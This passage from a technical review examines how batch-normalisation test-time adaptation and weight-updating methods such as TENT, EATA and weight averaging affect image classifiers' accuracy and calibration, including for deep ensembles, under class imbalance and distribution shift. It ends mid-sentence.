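The batch size needed for adaptation to help depends on how much the shift has raised the error. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, batches of four cut the error from 43.5% to 31.6%. In a test that moved gradually through all five severities, the unadapted network had an error of 24.7%, and batches of four raised it to 25.1%. On clean images, adaptation would presumably need even larger batches to avoid a noticeable loss of accuracy.

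Averaging the ensemble members' predictions may not remove this kind of error, because it cancels only the mistakes that members don't share. All the members adapt to the same images, so an unrepresentative batch is likely to affect them in similar ways.

### Unusual mixes of classes

Su and colleagues argue that small batches fail mainly because they contain too few classes, and only secondarily because they contain too few images. They calculate that a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images should include 9.34 of the ten classes on average, and a batch of two only 1.82. This calculation treats every way of dividing a batch among the classes as equally likely, which is wrong for independent draws. With K equally common classes, the expected number in a batch of n is

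K × [1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ].

This gives nearly all ten classes for a batch of 128 images, 8.1 for 16 images and 1.9 for two. Small batches do contain fewer classes, but the original formula underestimates how many, most of all in batches of a few dozen images or slightly fewer. For 16 images, it gives only 6.4 classes instead of 8.1.

Their main evidence is that pooling statistics from successive batches restores accuracy. But pooling adds both images and classes, so this result can't show which matters more. Separating the two requires varying the classes while holding the number of images fixed, as Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) did with batches of 500 in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*.

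An example shows why the mix of classes in a batch matters. Suppose a channel late in the network has activation 10 for cats and 0 for the nine other classes. On balanced data its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so normalising with the training statistics turns a cat's activation into (10 − 1)/3 = 3 and any other class's into −0.33. In a batch made only of cats, the mean is 10, and adaptation turns the average cat's activation into 0. Adaptation has then removed most of the network's best evidence for "cat", as it would remove a shift caused by fog.

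The results match this account. A ResNet-26 classified 95.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly without adaptation, but only 19.9% with it when each batch held one class. Accuracy fell most for the class that filled the batch. It fell less for rare or absent classes, and rose slightly for some of them. Vianna and colleagues attribute this to the last layers, where each class forms a tight cluster in its own direction. Subtracting one cluster's mean pushes that cluster towards the decision boundary and barely moves the others.

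This table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from the changes that Vianna and colleagues report. The last column shows results for their remedy, Hybrid-TTN, which adapts only some channels. The corrupted images use the highest corruption severity.

| Images in each batch | Source model | BN adaptation | Hybrid-TTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 clean, 10 classes | 93.5 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10 clean, 5 classes | 94.9 | 79.7 | 92.7 |
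| CIFAR-10 clean, 3 classes | 95.2 | 62.8 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 clean, 1 class | 95.0 | 19.9 | 87.0 |
| ImageNet clean, 500 classes | 69.7 | 69.1 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet clean, 10 classes | 69.8 | 55.1 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet clean, 1 class | 70.8 | 0.8 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10 corrupted, 10 classes | 53.1 | 78.3 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10 corrupted, 1 class | 59.2 | 17.0 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet corrupted, 500 classes | 14.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

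BN adaptation can also lower accuracy when class imbalance is milder than in a single-class batch. In a CIFAR-10 test with uneven class proportions drawn at random and most classes still present, it lowered accuracy on clean images by 10.0 points.

The same failure occurred in a medical task with two classes. The team trained a network to detect fatty liver in ultrasound images, 84% of which showed the disease, and tested it on images from the same hospital. With the original proportions, adaptation raised accuracy slightly, from 82.3% to 83.1%. With equal numbers of healthy and fatty livers, it lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 67.2%, and with only healthy livers, from 51.6% to 21.9%. Only the share of patients with the disease had changed, not the equipment or the kind of patient. A clinic that sees mostly healthy people could regularly produce mostly healthy batches.

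Researchers usually avoid this problem on standard benchmarks by shuffling the images first, as Schneider and colleagues advise. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a batch of 32 taken in class order could consist of a single class. A camera that films the same street for a minute produces a stream much more like the unshuffled set.

### Mixed conditions in one batch

Adaptation relies on all the images in a batch sharing the same shift. In the earlier example, the channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and 0.5 for both in fog. If half the batch is clean and half foggy, the combined mean is 1.25 and the combined standard deviation is about 1.09. The foggy images then have a normalised mean of −0.69, which is closer to the correct value of 0 than the −1.5 that the training statistics would give. But the normalised mean of the clean images,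 which was already correct, moves from 0 to +0.69.

Schneider and colleagues tested whether adaptation needs the images in a batch to share a corruption. They shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch mixed all the corruptions and severities. Adaptation then barely helped a ResNet-50, lowering its error from 61.1% to 60.9%. Two networks of the same size that used no batch statistics did better on the shuffled images, with errors of 57.3% and 56.8%, although the adapted ResNet-50 had beaten both on the unshuffled benchmark. This supports the explanation that adaptation works by removing a change that the images in a batch share.

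Results on other datasets are consistent with this. Adaptation cut the error from 63.8% to 59.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes. It cut the error on ObjectNet only from 78.2% to 76.0%, and this required large batches. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, so its images differ from ImageNet in many separate ways.

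Mixing corruptions doesn't always remove the whole benefit of adaptation. Su and colleagues tested batches of 200 CIFAR-10-C images at the highest severity. Adaptation lowered the error from 43.5% to 20.4% when the corruptions came one after another, but only to 33.8% when they were mixed, which cut the gain from about 23 points to 10. Some benefit may have remained because all the images were severely corrupted, so even a mixed batch had some changes in common, whereas the shuffled ImageNet-C mixed mild corruptions with severe ones. The two experiments also used different datasets and networks, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. Neither included clean images in the mixed batches, so they don't measure how much accuracy clean images would lose.

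### Differences between training images and test images

Even a large, balanced batch of clean images may have slightly different statistics from those stored in training, because researchers usually alter the training images. Vianna and colleagues, for example, added a four-pixel border to each CIFAR-10 image, cropped it at random to its original size and flipped some. The stored statistics describe these altered images, and the network learned to classify activations on the resulting scale. Test images are not padded or cropped, so normalising them with their own batch's statistics could put their activations on a slightly different scale.

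This cause could explain the 1.6-point drop in accuracy from BN adaptation on clean, balanced CIFAR-10 batches, because its effect would not shrink as batches grew. With 500 images and no shift, the bound L is only about 0.002, so sampling error should be small. In Schneider and colleagues' ImageNet results, however, the adapted model's accuracy approaches the source model's in large batches, which suggests that the effect is minor there.

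Neither experiment isolates the effect of augmentation, so this remains a hypothesis. A direct test would be to adapt the network on a large batch of its training images without padding, cropping or flipping, then measure accuracy on clean test images using those statistics. If accuracy still fell, neither a new distribution nor a small sample could explain it.

### Pooling statistics over time

One remedy is to gather statistics from more than the current batch. Su and colleagues use a running average,

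new mean = m × batch mean + (1 − m) × previous mean,

and do the same for the variance. A small m gives past batches more weight, and their method picks a smaller m when batches are small. On severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images that arrived one at a time, this cut the error from 89.8% to 25.0%. The error fell further, to 21.1%, when they also blended in the training statistics by a different amount in each layer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Test-time Batch Normalization*, similarly combine the training statistics with an average over all the test batches so far. They argue that both parts of the blend should describe a whole dataset, since single batches are unstable.

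A running average of the statistics may lag behind current conditions. Schneider and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to corrupted images, then tested it on clean ImageNet with the adapted statistics still in place. The network's error rate is about 24% with its training statistics. It averaged 44% with statistics from weather corruptions, 57% with those from blur and 94% with those from noise. A running average that still reflects earlier noisy images could therefore lower accuracy on clean ones far more than statistics from a small but current batch would. Su and colleagues tested their method only on corrupted images, so their results don't show how well it recovers when the corruption ends.

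### Adapting only some channels

Hybrid-TTN, the remedy in the table above, tries to avoid adapting the channels that carry class information. Vianna and colleagues based it on two observations. When they adapted a network only up to a certain layer, unusual class mixes did little harm in the early layers and much more in the late ones, where the classes are better separated. Different classes also affected different channels, so no fixed list of protected channels would suit every batch.

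Before deployment, the method runs training images through the network one class at a time. For each channel, it computes the squared Wasserstein distance between the statistics for that class and those for the whole training set. This distance is the channel's score for the class, so a channel that responds strongly to cats gets a high cat score.

For each test batch, the method sums these scores, weighted by the expected share of each class. In each layer, the channels with the highest totals keep their training statistics, and the rest adapt. The fraction of channels kept this way rises steadily from none in the first BN layer to all in the last. The first pass weights all classes equally. The network's predictions then give a better estimate of the class shares, which a second pass uses to choose the channels again.

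Most of the protection comes from the rule about depth. On clean CIFAR-10 batches containing only one class, full adaptation lowered accuracy by 75.1 points. Protecting the same share of each layer but picking the channels at random reduced the drop to 21.9 points. Using the scores with equal class shares reduced it to 14.1 points, and the second pass reduced it to 8.0. Knowing the true class shares would have reduced it only slightly further, to 7.8.

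Suppose every CIFAR-10 batch holds five classes and is either clean or severely corrupted. Full adaptation gains 9.0 points on the corrupted batches and loses 15.2 on the clean ones, so by the break-even formula from the first section, it raises overall accuracy only if more than 63% of batches are corrupted. Hybrid-TTN gains 19.1 points and loses 2.2, which lowers the threshold to 10%. With all ten classes in balance, the thresholds are 6% for full adaptation and 4% for Hybrid-TTN, and full adaptation gains about two points more on the corrupted batches. On corrupted ImageNet images from 500 classes, protecting channels reduces the gain by about a third.

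The method is less accurate than the source model in all of Vianna and colleagues' results on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although they describe it as beneficial even without covariate shift. The loss ranges from 0.2 points on ImageNet batches with 500 classes to 22.4 points on batches with one. The method therefore limits the loss on in-distribution images but doesn't eliminate it. It also needs training data before deployment, works only in networks with BN layers and takes about twice as long as ordinary BN adaptation.

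Hybrid-TTN's results were less consistent on ultrasound images from a second hospital. On batches of healthy livers only, it raised accuracy by 29.0 points from a low 34.6%, while full adaptation lost 11.9 points. On batches of fatty livers only, it lost 21.4 points, slightly less than the 24.0 that full adaptation lost. On the second hospital's own mix of patients, it gained only 0.9 points, while full adaptation gained 5.6.

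## How much accuracy does an ensemble lose under batch-normalisation adaptation?

Batch-normalisation (BN) adaptation can remove all the accuracy gained by ensembling. On ImageNet-V2, a near-replica of the ImageNet test set, it lowered the accuracy of ten averaged networks by 3.42 points, making them only as accurate as one ordinary network. In a different study, a ten-member ensemble lost no accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Batch size is the most likely reason for the difference, although nobody seems to have tested this on ensembles.

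### Corrupted data

Nado and colleagues ran the main experiment in 2020. They trained ten-member ensembles of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50s on ImageNet, and small fully connected networks on Criteo, a dataset for predicting whether someone will click an online advertisement. They compared single networks, temperature-scaled networks and ensembles, each with the training statistics and with BN adaptation. The test batches held 500 examples for CIFAR-10-C and Criteo and 100 for ImageNet-C. Criteo has no standard corruptions, so the team replaced input features with random values, with a probability that rose from 5% to 95%.

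On ImageNet-C, the ensemble with batch-normalisation adaptation had the best accuracy and Brier score of all the combinations. On CIFAR-10-C, its Brier score hardly changed as the corruption became more severe. On Criteo, predictions got worse as more features became random, but adaptation slowed the decline.

The team published most of these results as charts. Zhou and Levine (2021) give exact figures for their own ten-member ensembles in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The ImageNet-V2 row comes from Nado and colleagues and the others from Zhou and Levine. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last row shows networks trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits.

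| Test images | Single | Single, adapted | Ensemble | Ensemble, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.50 | 95.49 | 96.07 | 96.09 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 77.88 | 77.88 | 80.34 | 80.46 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.02 | 58.32 | 65.50 | 62.08 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 59.90 | 82.36 | 61.72 | 85.99 |
| CIFAR-100-C, severity 5 | 35.72 | 57.58 | 38.66 | 64.22 |
| ImageNet-C, all severities | 41.79 | 51.54 | 46.03 | 58.30 |
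| ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | 36.40 | 38.05 | 40.38 | 42.82 |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 76.99 | 73.43 | 79.52 | 76.84 |

On corrupted images, ensembling adds more accuracy after adaptation than before. The gain from averaging ten networks rises from 1.8 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, from 2.9 to 6.6 on CIFAR-100-C and from 4.2 to 6.8 on ImageNet-C. This may be because heavy corruption pushes unadapted members towards the same mistakes, which averaging can't correct, but neither study tested this explanation.

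### The loss on ImageNet-V2

Nado and colleagues show their results on ordinary test images only in charts. They write that ImageNet-V2 behaves similarly to the ordinary ImageNet test images, so the ImageNet-V2 numbers are the best available substitute.

Adaptation lowered accuracy by 3.70 points for the single network and by 3.42 for the ensemble. Before adaptation, the ensemble was 3.48 points more accurate than the single network. The adapted ensemble therefore scored 62.08%, compared with 62.02% for the unadapted single network, a difference of six images in 10,000. Running the ensemble takes about ten times as much computation as running the single network.

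The team describes this decline as small. It is small compared with the gains on heavily corrupted images, but it cancels out the improvement from adding nine networks.

Batch-normalisation adaptation increased the number of misclassified images by about a tenth for both the single network (from 37.98% to 41.68% of images) and the ensemble (from 34.50% to 37.92%). The ensemble lost slightly less accuracy because it made fewer mistakes before adaptation, so the smaller loss doesn't mean that averaging protected it.

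The adapted ensemble does keep a small advantage in its probabilities. Its Brier score is 0.502, compared with 0.514 for the unadapted single network. (The published values are a thousand times smaller, evidently because the team averaged over the 1,000 classes.)

### Why averaging doesn't cancel the loss

Adaptation worsened the ten-member ensemble's Brier score by 0.038, from 0.464 to 0.502, and the single network's by 0.033, from 0.514 to 0.547. If adaptation had only added independent, unbiased random errors to each member's probabilities, averaging the ten members would have removed nine-tenths of the resulting increase, and the ensemble's score would have worsened by about 0.003. This rough check suggests that the members largely share the errors adaptation causes.

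This suggests the members share most of the harm. The check isn't conclusive, because it treats the single network as a typical ensemble member. Adaptation also makes predictions less confident, which brings the members' probabilities closer together and could hide some independent errors.

The most likely explanation is that all ten members normalise with the same test images. If a batch contains too many dogs, they skew every member's normalisation statistics. The members have learned different filters, so the effects will differ, but all of them will tend to classify dogs less accurately. Any mismatch between the cropped training images and the uncropped test images would also affect every member. This is an inference, since Nado and colleagues did not test why averaging fails to help.

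Researchers could test whether unrepresentative batches cause the loss by shuffling the test images differently for each of the ten members, so that each image is normalised with a different batch each time. If unrepresentative batches are the cause, the resulting errors would be largely independent across members and averaging should remove most of them, whereas a loss caused by cropping would remain.

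Nado and colleagues tested a variant that computed the batch-normalisation statistics once, on the first batch of 500 images from each corrupted test set, and reused them for all later batches. Performance fell only marginally. As a possible remedy, each ensemble member could store statistics from a different batch in this way. This would also stop predictions from depending on which images are batched together, but later images would still need to have the same kind of shift as the stored batch.

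### Batch size

In Zhou and Levine's experiments, adaptation changed accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by at most 0.12 points, for both single networks and ensembles. Each method could see all 10,000 test images before making any predictions. They don't state how many images they used to compute each set of BN statistics, but if they used the whole test set, sampling error would have been negligible.

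Adaptation did not change the ensembles' accuracy, but it made their predicted probabilities slightly worse. Log loss rose from 0.122 to 0.124 for the CIFAR-10 ensemble and from 0.718 to 0.731 for the CIFAR-100 ensemble.

Small batches are a bigger problem on ImageNet because it has 1,000 classes. If all the classes were equally common, a random batch of 100 images would contain only about 95 of them. Nado and colleagues don't give the batch size for ImageNet-V2, but they used 100 in their main ImageNet-C experiment.

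If they also used batches of 100 here, the loss roughly fits the ImageNet results of Vianna and colleagues, who measured a loss of 0.6 points with batches of 500 that covered 500 classes. The sampling variance of a mean is inversely proportional to the number of images, so it is five times as large for a batch of 100 as for a batch of 500. If the accuracy loss grew in proportion, it would be about 3 points. This estimate ignores differences between the networks and the test sets, but it agrees with Schneider and colleagues' finding that adapted accuracy on clean ImageNet approaches the source model's as batches grow.

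Batch size may not explain all of the loss, and some of it may come from another cause, such as the difference in cropping. Nado and colleagues found that performance on ImageNet-C levelled off at batches of 100 to 250, with only slight improvements in accuracy beyond that. If small batches lowered accuracy by more than three points on ImageNet-V2, larger ones might be expected to help noticeably on corrupted images as well. Their conclusion that 100 examples are enough for strong performance is based on corrupted data, so it doesn't show that batches of 100 avoid a loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

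No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the ensemble test on clean images at several batch sizes, which would settle much of the uncertainty. Guha Majumdar and Saha came closest, with batches of 32, 128 and 512, but they tested one network and only on images with six types of corruption. Zamyatin and colleagues trained new deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, but none of the methods they compared adapts to the test images. The measured loss of 3.42 points therefore still comes from a 2020 test of one ensemble of ResNet-50s.

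### Confidence and calibration

On ImageNet-V2, adaptation improved the single network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.085 to 0.065 but worsened the ensemble's from 0.020 to 0.026.

The reason is probably that both adaptation and averaging lower confidence. Suppose three members classify a picture. Two predict "cat" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the third predicts "dog" with probability 0.7, leaving 0.3 for "cat". Their average confidence is 0.8, but the ensemble's probability for "cat" is only 0.67. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they predict different classes.

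Seligmann and colleagues measured this effect on clean CIFAR-10 images, in networks without batch normalisation. They used a signed version of ECE, which subtracts confidence from accuracy and is therefore negative for an overconfident model. It was −0.045 for a single network and +0.003 for a deep ensemble. Averaging raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.4% and must have lowered average confidence from about 97% to 94%, close to the ensemble's accuracy.

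Averaging can make an ensemble underconfident if its members aren't overconfident to begin with. Networks that used MC dropout had a signed error of +0.007, while an ensemble of them was underconfident, with an error of +0.031.

The ImageNet-V2 results fit this account. If the single network's errors in confidence were mostly overconfidence, its average confidence fell by 5.7 points under adaptation, from about 70.5% to 64.8%. Its accuracy fell by 3.7 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. The ensemble had little overconfidence to remove, so a similar drop in confidence would make it underconfident.

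The ensemble's ECE increases only slightly, though. With 10,000 images and the 30 bins that Nado and colleagues used for ImageNet, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of roughly 0.01 to 0.02 by chance.

Another of their experiments suggests that ensembles have little overconfidence to correct. They increased ε, the constant that a BN layer adds to the variance, which shrinks the layer's outputs and tends to make predictions less extreme. On ordinary test images, this noticeably improved the ECE of single networks without hurting accuracy. For ensembles, any increase above the default made results worse. The team suggests this is because averaging has already smoothed the predictions.

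On ImageNet-C, adaptation also worsened the ensemble's ECE. Nado and colleagues attribute this to the number of bins, but that is unlikely to be the main cause, because Zhou and Levine used a different scheme, with 20 bins holding equal numbers of images, and found a much larger increase, from 0.073 to 0.259.

The figures suggest that the adapted ensemble was severely underconfident. The adapted single networks classified 51.5% of images correctly and had an ECE of 0.171, so their average confidence was about 69% or 34% if their errors in confidence were mostly in one direction. Averaging their predictions can't raise that confidence, and the ensemble's accuracy was 58.3%. The lower figure fits the ensemble's ECE of 0.259 better, because it implies underconfidence of at least 24 points, while the higher figure allows overconfidence of at most 10 points.

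Such an ensemble is right much more often than its probabilities imply, so someone who sends all low-confidence cases to a human expert would send far too many. Temperature scaling could raise its confidence, but choosing the temperature normally requires labelled images from the same conditions.

The problem doesn't occur everywhere. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, adaptation improved the ensemble's ECE from 0.168 to 0.032.

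### Shifts that adaptation makes worse

Adaptation can also lower accuracy when the data have clearly shifted. When Zhou and Levine tested networks trained on house numbers on handwritten digits, adaptation lowered the single network's accuracy by 3.56 points and the ensemble's by 2.68. The adapted ensemble, at 76.84%, was again about as accurate as one unadapted network, at 76.99%. The two kinds of image differ in much more than the mean and variance of each channel, which may be why matching these didn't help.

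Nado and colleagues also found that an EfficientNet, a type of image network, did worse on ImageNet-C with BN adaptation than with its training statistics. It had been trained by a method called Noisy Student, in which one network labels unlabelled photographs, here 300 million, and a second network learns from those labels with noise added during training.

The team thinks many of the extra photographs resembled the corrupted ones. If so, the training statistics would suit corrupted images fairly well, and a small test batch would give a poorer estimate. Schneider and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for networks trained on billions of Instagram images. Neither study adapted an ensemble of such networks. If adaptation harms the members in the same way, as it seems to on ImageNet-V2, averaging their predictions would not undo the harm.

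Adapting fewer layers isn't always safer. Nado and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network with only its last BN layer adapted performed noticeably worse on corrupted images than the same network without adaptation. They conclude that the last layer can't correct the misalignment in all the earlier ones. Vianna and colleagues' results give a second reason not to adapt the last layers, since unusual mixes of classes cause most of their harm there.

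### Tumour images from a new hospital

BN adaptation worked much better on Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test images come from a hospital that contributed no training images, and they look the most different from those of the other hospitals. Seligmann and colleagues tested several Bayesian methods and ensembles on Camelyon17, both with the BN statistics from training and with those of each test batch.

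With the training statistics, the models were less accurate on the new hospital's images than on in-distribution ones, and results varied widely between training runs. Batch statistics eliminated this gap, made results much more consistent, and significantly improved accuracy and calibration on the new hospital's images. The team concluded that much of Camelyon17's apparent difficulty came from batch normalisation and left the dataset out of its main comparison.

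The published chart covers only the OOD images, so it doesn't show whether batch statistics changed accuracy on images from the original hospitals. A loss there would also narrow the accuracy gap between the original and new hospitals, but it couldn't explain the improvement at the new one.

Differences in staining and scanning probably explain why adaptation helped so much. They change the colours of all the images from one hospital in a similar way, so the whole batch shares the shift.

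Bayesian methods that build an ensemble by drawing many sets of weights from a learned distribution have a further reason to use test-batch statistics. The stored statistics describe the activations that one set of weights produces, so they may not suit a new draw, and adaptation may have something to correct even when the images haven't shifted. Researchers can instead recompute the statistics on training data, but this takes an extra pass for every draw.

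A hospital would still need to watch the mix of patients in each batch. Batches of mostly healthy tissue could lower accuracy in tumour detection, as batches of healthy livers did in Vianna and colleagues' ultrasound test. An ensemble whose members all normalise with the same batch would probably lose accuracy too.

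## What do methods that update weights at test time cost on the original distribution?

Methods that update a network's weights at test time can lower its accuracy on ordinary images, both while it adapts to those images and after it has adapted to corrupted ones. The second effect is called forgetting. In networks with batch normalisation (BN), most of the accuracy lost while adapting to ordinary images comes from the BN statistics, not the weight updates. Forgetting grows with the learning rate, and averaging the updated weights with the source model's weights removes much of it.

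### Training on the network's own confidence

TENT, which many later methods build on, has no labels to learn from, so it trains the network to be more confident. It minimises the entropy of the predictions, which Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, write as

E(x) = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely.

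For each batch, TENT normalises with the batch's own statistics, as BN adaptation does, and makes its predictions. It then takes a small gradient step to lower the average entropy of those predictions. The step changes only the learned scale γ and shift β of each BN channel, about 53,000 parameters in a ResNet-50, and the new values carry over to the next batch. Lowering entropy helps when confident predictions are mostly right, but it can also reinforce mistakes.

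Suppose a single BN channel decides between "cat" and "dog". Its output is z = γx̂ + β, with γ = 1 and β = 0 at the start, and the probability of "dog" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A picture of a cat has x̂ = 0.405, so the network wrongly answers "dog" with probability 0.60. With two classes, the slope of the entropy is

dE/dz = −z × p × (1 − p) = −0.405 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.097.

Entropy therefore falls as z rises. With a learning rate of 1, which is unrealistically large but keeps the example short, one step raises β to 0.097 and γ to 1.039. This raises the probability of "dog" to 0.627 and lowers entropy from 0.673 to 0.661, as intended, but the network is now more confident in a wrong answer.

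The step also affects other pictures. The network originally classified a second cat picture, with x̂ = −0.05, correctly as "cat" with probability 0.51. After the update, z is 0.045 and the network classifies the picture as "dog", also with probability 0.51. The next step will push it further towards "dog". The update would have been the same if the first picture had shown a dog, because the formula doesn't use the true label.

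In the extreme case, the network assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty. This outcome, called collapse, has zero entropy, so the objective does not rule it out.

The experiments below update single networks. In a deep ensemble, each member would become more confident in its own predictions, and averaging their predictions would correct the resulting mistakes only where the members disagreed.

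### Accuracy while adapting to clean images

Researchers can measure the loss in clean accuracy by adapting a network to clean images and scoring its predictions as it adapts, or by adapting it to corrupted images first and then testing it on clean ones. Only the second test measures forgetting. Resetting the network after every batch prevents forgetting, but not a loss that arises within a single batch.

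In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) scored predictions during adaptation as part of TTAB, a benchmark of test-time adaptation methods. They used CIFAR-10.1 (the newly collected CIFAR-10 test set) and uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images that arrived in uneven class proportions. The table gives percentage accuracy, calculated from their error rates. "Reset" means the method returned to the source model after each batch.

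| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10, mild class imbalance | CIFAR-10, severe class imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 87.2 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| BN adaptation | 81.0 | 81.8 | 22.2 |
| TENT, reset | 81.4 | 82.4 | 23.2 |
| TENT | 82.1 | 83.8 | 23.7 |
| SHOT, reset | 88.2 | 93.4 | 89.9 |
| SHOT | 85.2 | 89.3 | 60.9 |
| NOTE | 87.3 | 93.6 | 91.0 |

TENT lost 5.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 68.5 under severe class imbalance. BN adaptation alone lost slightly more in every column, so TENT's entropy updates recovered a point or two rather than causing the losses. The losses probably occur because normalising with an unusual mix of classes removes evidence about the class, a problem Vianna and colleagues identified. NOTE, which keeps a buffer of past images to even out the stream, lost almost nothing.

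SHOT updates the layers before the final classifier, using the network's own predictions as labels, and the benchmark lists it as leaving the BN statistics unchanged. Under severe imbalance, it lost 2.3 points when reset after each batch but 31.3 when its updates accumulated, so most of the loss here came from drift in the weights.

Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to choose learning rates and numbers of steps, to estimate each method's potential. Someone without labels would probably do worse. Guha Majumdar and Saha also compared TENT and EATA with BN adaptation on corrupted images, condition by condition.

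### Accuracy on clean images after adapting to corrupted ones

Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2024) studied forgetting directly in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*. They used TENT to adapt a ResNet-50 to 40,000 ImageNet images with one type of corruption at medium severity, then tested it on the other 10,000 images, both clean and with each of the 15 corruptions. They repeated this for every corruption.

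Averaged over the 15 runs, increasing the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered the error on the corruption used for adaptation by 1.7 points but raised the error on clean images by 3.9 points. The increase on clean images ranged from 1.3 points after adapting to brightness to 6.6 after adapting to defocus blur. The higher rate also raised the error on unrelated corruptions, for example by 5.7 points on low-contrast images after adapting to Gaussian noise.

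The higher rate gives a net gain in accuracy only if at least 70% of later images have the corruption used for adaptation, according to the break-even formula from the first section. This assumes the rest are clean and the weights don't change again.

These figures compare two adapted networks, so they don't give the total loss relative to the source model. They also reflect only the effect of the weights, because TENT recomputes BN statistics for every batch. Schneider and colleagues found much larger losses when a network classified clean images using BN statistics from corrupted ones.

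### EATA

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) introduced EATA, which adds a sample filter and a penalty to entropy minimisation. The filter skips images with high-entropy predictions, which are more likely to be wrong. It also skips images whose predicted probabilities closely resemble the recent average, because they add little new information. Skipping images saves computation and makes it harder for a common class to dominate the updates.

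The penalty limits changes to weights that matter for the original distribution:

R = Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of an adjustable weight, θᵢ⁰ is its value in the source model and ωᵢ is its importance. EATA minimises the entropy of the model's predictions on the selected images plus a multiple of R. If two weights have importances of 4 and 0.1, moving each by 0.1 adds 0.04 to R for the first and 0.001 for the second, so the second can adapt much more freely.

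The importance ωᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, estimated as the average squared gradient of the classification loss on in-distribution images. If ωᵢ is large, a small change in the weight would noticeably alter the predictions. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), a follow-up, explains how to estimate ωᵢ without labels. The network labels a set of in-distribution images itself, and EATA computes the importances once, before adaptation starts.

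The 2022 paper reports that EATA reduces forgetting on in-distribution test images. EATA's main practical drawback, which Marsden and colleagues point out, is that it needs data from the original distribution, and someone who downloads a trained network may not have any.

EATA also helps on long runs of corrupted images, but it can still do worse than leaving the weights alone. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, repeated the usual sequence of 15 corruptions 20 times, with batches of 64. On ImageNet-C, TENT's average accuracy fell to 11.1%, below the source model's 18.0%, while EATA reached 43.3%. On CIFAR-10-C, EATA reached 61.6%, compared with 20.1% for TENT and 56.5% for the source model, but BN adaptation alone, which doesn't update the weights, reached 79.1%.

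### Averaging weights with the source model

Marsden and colleagues limit drift without using any original data. After each update, their method moves the weights slightly back towards the source model:

θₜ₊₁ = αθₜ + (1 − α)θ₀.

Here θₜ is the current set of adjustable weights and θ₀ is the source model's. They set α to 0.99 in their main experiments, so each batch removes 1% of the distance between the two. If the updates stop, the distance halves about every 69 batches. If every update moves the weights by the same amount u in the same direction, the distance levels off where

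d = 0.99(d + u),

which gives d = 99u. Without averaging, it would keep growing.

Weight averaging runs only one network, unlike a deep ensemble. It works when the two sets of weights lie in the same low-loss region, as those of networks fine-tuned from the same starting point usually do. The extra memory is negligible because only the normalisation layers change. Researchers also average standard and robustly trained models, for a different purpose.

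In the forgetting experiment, averaging cut the extra error on clean images from 3.9 points to 0.9. The higher learning rate still lowered error on the corruption used for adaptation by 1.8 points, about as much as without averaging. The share of corrupted images needed to justify the higher learning rate fell from 70% to 34%.

The accuracy lost under shift depends on how the images arrive. The table shows average error rates (%) before and after Marsden and colleagues added averaging to a version of their method that already gave more weight to confident and varied predictions.

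| Order of the shifted images | Source model | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of shift after another | 61.7 | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| All types mixed | 57.7 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| Sorted by class | 54.6 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
| Mixed types, sorted by class | 48.8 | 61.1 | 44.9 |

Averaging lowered accuracy by half a point when all the shifts were mixed and improved it in the other three settings. The gain was largest on images sorted by class, where repeated updates on narrow data had made the network worse than the source model. Mixed data are more varied, so the updates cause less harmful drift for averaging to correct.

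But averaging the weights doesn't correct the BN statistics. When Marsden and colleagues sorted ImageNet-C by class, recomputing the BN statistics raised a ResNet-50's error by 13.8 points, to 95.8%. They therefore used networks without BN for the sorted streams. A BN network with averaged weights could still lose much of its accuracy on a clean batch from one class.

### Teacher-student averaging

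Teacher-student methods such as CoTTA keep two copies of the network. The student learns from the teacher's predictions on the test images, usually with one copy seeing a distorted version of each image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

teacherₙ = β × teacherₙ₋₁ + (1 − β) × studentₙ.

Here β is a constant, usually 0.999, not a BN shift. The teacher is a kind of ensemble over time, but it averages the weights of many successive versions of one network, not their predictions. Averaging smooths out noise in individual updates, so the teacher's predictions should be more reliable than the student's.

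Sójka and colleagues show why this may not last. Expanding the formula gives

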